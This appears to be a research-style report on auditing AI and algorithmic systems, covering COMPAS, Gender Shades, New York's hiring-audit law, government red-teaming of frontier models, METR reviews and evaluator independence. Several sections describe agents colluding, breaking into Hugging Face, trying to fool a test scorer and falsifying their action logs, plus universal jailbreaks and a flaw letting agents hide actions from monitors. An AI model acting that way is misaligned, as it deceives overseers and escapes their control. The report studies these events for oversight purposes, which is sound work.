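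Nanda's team has since lowered its ambitions. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) describes its move from trying to understand models completely to working on tasks where researchers can measure progress with today's models. One reason was that simple steering worked better than complex methods in Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises tests. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, summarises him as thinking that the most ambitious vision for the field is "probably dead". But Nanda said in the interview that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

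He recommends combining several imperfect methods, since internal ones may catch faults that the others miss. How much this helps depends on whether the methods miss different faults. For example, two methods that detect 58% and 40% of faults would together detect about 75% if their misses were independent, but only 58% if the second found nothing that the first missed. AuditBench gave the investigator only one extra tool at a time, so it can't show which case is closer to the truth. Its two case studies suggest that the gain from adding internal methods may be small, since black-box tools found both faults and the white-box tools found only one.

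## What have audits of real systems found, and what changed afterwards?

Experiments with planted faults measure how often auditors find them, but they can't show whether audits protect anyone. To learn that, we need to look at audits of systems that were in use or about to be released. For each audit, we need to know what access the auditors had, what they found, whether the developer already knew, and what changed afterwards. An audit that finds a fault the developer already knew about may inform the public, but it adds little to the developer's own testing.

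### COMPAS

In May 2016, ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, published *Machine Bias*, its study of the COMPAS risk score. Julia Angwin and her colleagues used a public records request to get the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They searched court records to see who had been charged with a new crime within two years. They never saw the formula and couldn't submit test cases, so they had less than black-box access.

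COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10, and the journalists counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. The table gives their results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
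| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied in July 2016 that this was the wrong comparison. It argued that a judge sees the score without knowing who will reoffend, so a high score should mean the same thing for everyone. The reoffending rates among flagged defendants were fairly close, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white ones. Northpointe also argued that the score ranked defendants about equally well within each group.

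The two sides were arguing about which numbers mattered, and no score could have satisfied both. Alexandra Chouldechova explained why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, d the detection rate, and v the share of flagged people who reoffend. Then

false alarm rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × d

Suppose that, among both Black and white defendants, 61% of those flagged as high risk reoffend and 60% of those who reoffend had been flagged. With the reoffending rates in Broward County, the false alarm rate, meaning the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged, is then about 41% for Black defendants and 25% for white ones. To equalise the false alarm rates, at least one of the first two percentages would have to differ between the groups. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result, with exceptions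 only when predictions are perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

This explains why the audit produced a dispute instead of a correction. Nobody had agreed on a criterion for fairness beforehand, so Northpointe could accept most of the figures while denying that they revealed a fault. The company already knew that race could affect scores indirectly. Its co-founder Tim Brennan told ProPublica that it was hard to build an accurate score without items such as poverty and joblessness, which can correlate with race. Whether COMPAS was fair remains unsettled. The records show who was caught, not who committed a crime, so p may be too high for a group that the police watch more closely.

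Courts kept using COMPAS. In July 2016, in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the scores but required a written warning about their limits. The warning had to mention that the company kept its method secret and that studies had raised questions about how the scores treated minorities. The ruling did not require any change to the program.

ProPublica published its data, which allowed other people to check its analysis. In 2019, the economist Matias Barenstein reported that the journalists had applied the two-year cut-off correctly to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, which left too many reoffenders in the data. The mistake inflated the first and last rows of the table, but not the two error rates at the centre of the dispute.

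### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. This audit had an easier criterion, because nobody disputes that a wrong guess is an error. With the same black-box access as any customer, Buolamwini and Gebru submitted photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and compared error rates by sex and skin tone. Each product misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

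In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies that the first study had not named. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
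| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

This is some of the best evidence that a public audit can lead to corrections. All three named companies had released new versions, and the largest improvements were for the group the audit had shown they served worst. Amazon and Kairos, which sold similar products but were not named, still had error rates like those the named companies had a year earlier.

Still, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the audit. Without earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, we don't know whether they had improved too. Microsoft said it had already taken steps to improve accuracy, and IBM released its new version within weeks of the first audit, which suggests IBM had started work earlier. The follow-up also used the same photographs, so a company could have improved more on this test than it did for customers. In IBM's own test of its new version,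 on a similar set of photographs, the error rate for darker-skinned women was about 3.5%, far below the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini measured.

Lower error rates also did not settle whether companies should sell software that infers people's gender from their faces. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would stop offering this feature.

### A city that made audits compulsory

ProPublica and the Gender Shades researchers chose which systems to examine, whereas New York City made employers arrange audits. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit every year for automated tools that screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that they use the tool.

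The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Its main measure is the impact ratio, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as

impact ratio = selection rate for a category / selection rate for the most often selected category

Suppose a tool recommends 400 of 1,000 men and 140 of 500 women for interview. The selection rates are 40% and 28%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.7. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool.

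The measure also covers only one kind of fault. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1, although it would be useless for finding good employees. A tool that rejected most applicants over 50 could also have ratios close to 1, because the audit doesn't cover age. Gerchick et al. (2025) note that some auditors who have done these audits say the audits are not full evaluations of a hiring tool. Cen and Alur add that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

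Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). By early November 2024, Gerchick and co-authors could find only 44 reports, covering 116 audits.

An employer that has published no report may not be using such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't apply to it. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence. An employer whose recruiters read a score alongside each CV could conclude that the tool is exempt, and an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is right.

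In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 and called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality and independence of the bias audits, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. If all 17 were real violations and included the one the department found, it had detected about 6% of them. The department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

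The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it was relying on complaints, which would have missed many of them.

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better complaint handling, closer reviews of bias audits and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to look for violations without a complaint or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, and DLA Piper, which advises employers on compliance, both expect more structured enforcement. Neither reports that any employer changed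 a hiring tool because of an audit, the change that would matter most to applicants.

### Government tests of frontier models

Developers have fixed faults that government testers found in the most capable language models. Most of this work is voluntary. The main testers are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the US. Most of the details come from two accounts the developers published on the same day in September 2025.

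According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both organizations tested the company's classifiers, which detect dangerous requests and answers, before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers could use models with full, partial or no protection. They also saw the design of the safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores for each attempt. This let them concentrate on faults Anthropic had not already found.

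Testers got past early classifiers with hidden instructions and disguised requests. They also developed a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats safeguards across many different harmful requests. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to address the underlying weakness instead of just blocking that method. That is a better remedy than training a system on known failures, although Anthropic doesn't report how many similar attacks still worked afterwards. Anthropic also found some of the weaknesses only after deployment, with the testers' help.

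OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The tests began in May 2025, before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers prototype safeguards, models with certain restrictions removed and the written reasoning of the models that monitored users. It also switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to product changes, others to better enforcement or retrained classifiers. One group of faults had allowed harmful material to pass in or out without triggering moderation.

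As OpenAI points out, attackers would not have this access, so a fault the testers found in a week might take an outsider much longer to find. The tests are therefore a good way to find weaknesses before attackers do, but they don't reliably show how likely an attack is. By the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger.

CAISI's best-documented finding probably came too late to count as a fault caught before release. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, but attacked the released product. It found two security flaws that it first thought were harmless because other protections blocked them. It then combined them with an attack on the language model, and about half the time this gave it control of what the agent could access. OpenAI described the flaws as novel and fixed them within one business day. Someone testing the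 software and the model separately could easily have concluded that both were safe enough.

Both institutes have publicly supported these accounts. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the in-depth access, and NIST refers to "concrete security improvements", but neither gives independent figures for how much the safeguards improved.

Sometimes testers can't confirm that a fix worked. In tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

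Evaluators also have little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model but got four. Several evaluators have adopted a standard that says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Developers can also refuse testing. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times story summarised in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). A few weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. The previous version, Mythos 5, took 17 of those actions. The testers had switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access, so these figures don't describe ordinary use.

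Anthropic then paused some outside security tests and tightened its monitoring. In its own simulations, the share of runs with severely harmful actions fell from about 80% for Mythos 5 to 30% for Mythos 5.1. This may be a real improvement, but the institute that had reported the problem had no chance to check it before release.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An outside reviewer can also examine a developer's argument that its model is safe. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done this for Anthropic's sabotage reports, which cover the risk that a model deliberately undermines the people using or overseeing it.

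METR (2025) reviewed the first of these reports, in which Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts and other material, so METR could judge whether the redactions hid anything important from the public. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, from 11 February and 3 March 2026. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) found that the March version presented the evidence clearly on the whole but would benefit from more analysis in places. METR expected Anthropic to publish something close to that version and said it would issue a new review if the published text changed in ways that affected its opinion. In May, METR published reviews of two versions of another Anthropic argument,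 that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development.

In these cases, the documented change was a revised report. That can be valuable, because a developer who relies on a weak argument may release a dangerous model. But METR was mainly checking conclusions drawn from tests that Anthropic had designed and run. A reviewer in this position can notice a gap in the tests or a conclusion that doesn't follow, but is less likely to find behaviour that the tests never produced.

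In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that newer Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The incidents show that a favourable review of one claim provides little evidence about other kinds of failure. METR's reviews may still have been right, since they concerned other models and much worse outcomes.

### Investigating the Hugging Face breach

METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents followed a security breach in July 2026. Agents meant to work separately on a security test had communicated with one another and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI later invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, to examine what the agents had done.

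Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and spoke in some depth to nine of the company's researchers. They relied mainly on a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and full written reasoning. They could not question the main model involved, and could get data from OpenAI's systems only by asking for it.

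More data improved the investigators' findings. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. This selection was likely to leave out agents that used the message board but did not attack anyone. After the investigators raised the problem, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts selected by whether the agent had used the board, though the investigators already had some of these. They learned only then that a word they had taken for a project phase was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

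OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions and a period from 26 June to 13 July. The table shows some of what the investigation could and couldn't answer.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How many agents were involved? | About 1,200 used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack |
| Which models were they? | About 95% were an internal research model and 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, a public one |
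| What was the apparent motive? | Mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so as to fool it |
| Did agents falsify records of their actions? | Yes, in at least 96 transcripts, though the cases found were small trials |
| Was this part of a wider pattern? | Outside the agreed scope |
| How did the behaviour arise in training? | Outside the agreed scope |
| Will OpenAI's corrections work? | Outside the agreed scope |

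The report leaves out the questions a regulator would most want answered. OpenAI had said publicly that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. This was outside the report's scope, so it doesn't establish whether OpenAI could have caught the problem two months earlier.

The investigators also checked how complete their records were by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, though many transcripts had small gaps. Agents had also communicated outside the board. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the board, they had enough control over the system hosting it that they could have deleted or edited messages fairly easily. Wijk and colleagues think important changes to the messages are unlikely but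 can't rule them out.

Auditors normally use logs to check what a system did, so the falsified records are a warning for anyone who audits AI agents. These agents had learned to run one command while the transcript showed another. The falsifications the investigators found were easy to recognise. They might have missed more skilful ones, although they would then probably have found some attempts of intermediate quality.

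Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. It made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for an early chart, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

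Their broad findings still seem fairly secure, because the messages and the transcripts are two different records of the same events. The estimates of how often agents tried to tamper with records are weaker. A classifier found clear interest in tampering among at least 20% of the agents, while looser criteria in earlier analyses gave about 50%.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. This is a modest change to credit to the assessment, since it did not examine OpenAI's corrections. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called on companies to record such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

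### The faults nobody counts

None of these cases shows what share of a real system's faults an audit finds. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports, but we don't know how many faults there were to find. Later failures reveal some of the faults that auditors missed, but nobody systematically compares those failures with earlier audits.

The published cases are also a selected sample. A developer has good reasons to publicise a fault it fixed in a day and to keep quiet about one it can't fix. According to NPR, no common standard governs what evaluators' reports include. Selection can also favour failures, because journalists and academics are more likely to publish a striking failure than a test that found nothing. Counting the successes and failures in this section would therefore tell us very little about how well audits usually work.

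Companies could estimate the number of missed faults by having two teams test the same version separately. Suppose one team finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 12, or a third. If it also found a third of all the faults, there are about 30. The teams have found 18 between them, so they missed about 12. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping.

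The estimate assumes that the two teams work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious faults, so their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. CAISI and UK AISI both tested Anthropic's classifiers, but they worked in partnership, and Anthropic did not publish how much their findings overlapped.

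## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

A developer that chooses the auditor and sets the terms can influence an audit before it begins. Anthropic could decline UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, whereas Northpointe had no say in ProPublica's study of COMPAS. How much this influence distorts an auditor's report depends on what the auditor could lose by reporting bad news.

### Internal, hired and uninvited auditors

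If the bank wants to know whether its chatbot leaks customers' details, it can ask its own audit department or hire an outside firm. A regulator, journalist or academic might also examine the chatbot without the bank choosing or paying them. Each arrangement can bias the audit in a different way.

| | Internal auditor | Outside auditor hired by the bank | Auditor the bank neither hires nor pays |
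|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Managers may steer the work away from their own decisions | The contract may leave out the riskiest systems | The auditor chooses, but can examine only what it can get access to |
| Timing | Can start early, but managers can cut it short | The bank sets the dates, often just before release | Usually after release, when customers may already have suffered harm |
| Findings | Bad news may hurt the auditor's career | Bad news may cost the firm its next contract | Striking faults may attract more readers or funding |
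| Publication | The report usually stays inside the bank | The contract may let the bank edit or withhold the report | The auditor decides |

More independent auditors often have less access. A developer's own audit department can read every log, while an uninvited academic may only be able to chat with the product. AI evaluators who want more than that have to negotiate with the developer. Dave Kasten of the research organisation Palisade told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

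The best-known warning about hired auditors comes from accounting, where Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron while also earning millions in consulting fees from it. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud, and Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions. But one scandal can't show how often fees distort audits, or whether a different arrangement would work better.

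### An experiment with pollution auditors

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, certain industrial plants there had been required to submit a yearly pollution audit to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and take measurements. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was often less than the measurements cost, so some auditors had probably never taken them.

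The experiment lasted two years and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose half of the plants in each region for a new system with four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate that covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
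- In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate these repeat measurements showed them to be.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the agency also took unannounced measurements at a random sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the true pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of these were just below the limit, perhaps because much lower readings would have looked suspicious. Under the new system, the share of false readings was 23 percentage points lower, at about 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement doesn't seem to have come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

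About six months after the last audit visit, the plants in the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest reductions, which is consistent with the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for them. Because the researchers assigned plants at random, this is stronger evidence that auditing reduced harm than the fall in error rates after Gender Shades, which had no randomly assigned comparison group.

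Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment can't show which mattered most, or that random assignment alone would have cut false reports by 80%. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped.

Gujarat's old system also looked strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Such rules evidently do little if nobody checks the auditors' work.

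### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. The most general lesson is probably that the same auditor may report differently depending on who pays them and who checks their work. AI evaluators are unlikely to be an exception.

Gujarat's remedy is harder to apply to AI. An auditor can compare a pollution reading with a legal limit, and another person can measure the same chimney two weeks later. With AI, competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model is deceptive, and the developer may have replaced the model before anyone repeats the test. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant that broke the rules, whereas an AI evaluator often has nobody to report to except the developer and the public.

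AI evaluators also have few potential clients. A Gujarat auditor who lost one plant as a client could seek work from hundreds of others, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Losing access to one company's models could end much of an evaluator's work, even if the evaluator never charged a fee.

There may still be a way to check AI auditors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An overseer could use AuditBench's planted faults in this way, slipping a model with a known fault in among those an auditor examines and checking whether the auditor reports it. An auditor who missed the fault might be incompetent rather than dishonest, but anyone relying on its reports would want to know in either case.

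### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", in a passage quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

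A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work. Six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. METR may question the redactions publicly without revealing the redacted material.

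Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which has the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, needs the company's approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture also evaluates Anthropic's models, and NPR reports that it has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. Andersen had a similar conflict when it earned consulting fees from Enron. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets that standard may depend on how much its other business with Anthropic is worth to it.

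### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak, who had led the 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning, was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI told her she was dismissed for opening an executive's email. She said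 she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove that access.

OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It told NPR that the three had violated its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to judge which account is right.

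The dismissals could weaken future audits even if OpenAI's account is correct. The METR and Redwood investigators, for example, relied on OpenAI's staff for data, and employees who don't know what they may share will probably share less. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's leadership asking it to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

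### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with the four outside evaluators on 16 November. The table draws on the terms that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
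| Apollo Research | Whether training encouraged models to work secretly against OpenAI, whether they have tried, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, over four months | OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in its largest training run based on rewards | Saved versions of the model, with records of its behaviour and of OpenAI's monitoring | Covers one training run, less than METR had proposed |
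| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of whether trained models behave as intended | Selected models, the tests, their results and safety documents, over six weeks | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | OpenAI's internal models and systems | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

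Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect a reader's ability to judge its conclusions. If an employee reveals a problem in an interview, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Apollo's follow-up questions about confidential matters must go through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

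These terms protect Apollo's freedom to reach its own conclusions better than its freedom to choose what to investigate. A Gujarat plant with similar powers could have told its auditor which chimneys to measure, even if it couldn't alter the readings. METR has more freedom because it can set its own priorities within the one training run.

Mother Jones argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what the investigators examine. The magazine has its own conflict of interest, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. But thezvi, who welcomes the agreements, also thinks they fall well short of employee-level access, and points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The three dismissed researchers see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

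OpenAI describes this as a first phase. It plans to let Transluce return for about eight weeks in early 2027 to study, among other things, how test results affect decisions to release models. That work would come closer to showing whether OpenAI acts on bad results.

### Can an evaluator be independent without charging a fee?

METR accepts no payment from AI companies or their employees, though the companies let it use their models for free. It relies on donations and raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). METR has acknowledged that free use and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

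Gyges doesn't think METR is independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. His other objection, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, seems more serious. Even if donations replaced an auditor's fee, METR would still need Anthropic to give it access to an unreleased model.

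METR's recent reports provide some evidence about whether this dependence has made it timid. The companies' rights differed from one report to the next.

| Report | The company's rights | What METR could say about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's report on misaligned models, 20 October | Could veto publication or redact any part | That Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring, with Redwood, 22 October | Only a broad public summary, which OpenAI could redact | Could not disclose redactions independently |
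| Assessment of how fast Anthropic's AI research is accelerating, 5 November | Could redact non-public information | That Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal report. METR and Redwood found a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring system that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had fixed the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

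In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR was evidently willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, though nobody can tell whether it would have gone further if its access had been guaranteed.

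Readers have to take much of the November assessment on trust because parts of it were redacted. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the outset that METR had the right to tell readers about redactions, which is a real improvement on its terms at OpenAI. Still, the more evidence a company withholds, the more the report's value depends on the evaluator's independence.

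### Proposed remedies

A simple calculation helps to compare the proposals. Suppose an evaluator earns F from a developer, and a critical report would lower its chance of being hired again by r. If the evaluator softens the report, there is a probability q that someone will find out, and the evaluator then loses L. It pays to soften the report if

r × F > q × L

If the fee at stake (F) is $1 million and a critical report has a 40% chance (r) of losing it, the report costs the evaluator $400,000 on average. If being caught softening the report would cost $3 million but has only a 5% chance of happening, the expected penalty is $150,000, so softening costs less than honesty. At a 20% chance, the expected penalty is $600,000, and honesty costs less. For an evaluator that charges no fee, F is the value of continued access.

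*Pooled funding* takes the fee out of the developer's control. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so the smallest contribution would pay for at most ten. The fund would need managers independent of the companies, and competitors who pool money may face antitrust objections. Pooled funding also wouldn't stop a company from refusing access to an assessor it disliked.

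*Random assignment* brings r close to zero, since a developer can't reward a lenient evaluator by choosing it again, but it matches evaluators to tasks less well. A biology specialist can't easily replace a team that studies models' internal activity, so the draw would have to be limited to evaluators qualified for the task, and there are few of these. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Companies would also have to trust an evaluator they didn't choose with their secrets.

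*Accreditation* would set minimum standards of competence, security and independence, and evaluators who broke them could lose their accreditation. But it could keep out small newcomers, and experts would first have to agree on the standards. Gujarat's certificates show that accreditation achieves little if q is close to zero.

*An overseer of auditors* could raise q. In 2002, the year after Enron's collapse, the United States created a non-profit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. An overseer of AI auditors could check their work by repeating some of their tests or planting faults for them to find. Repeating one audit in five at the original cost would add about 20% to the total bill. The overseer would also need to see the same confidential material as the auditors and hire experts at least as good as them, though auditors are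 already scarce.

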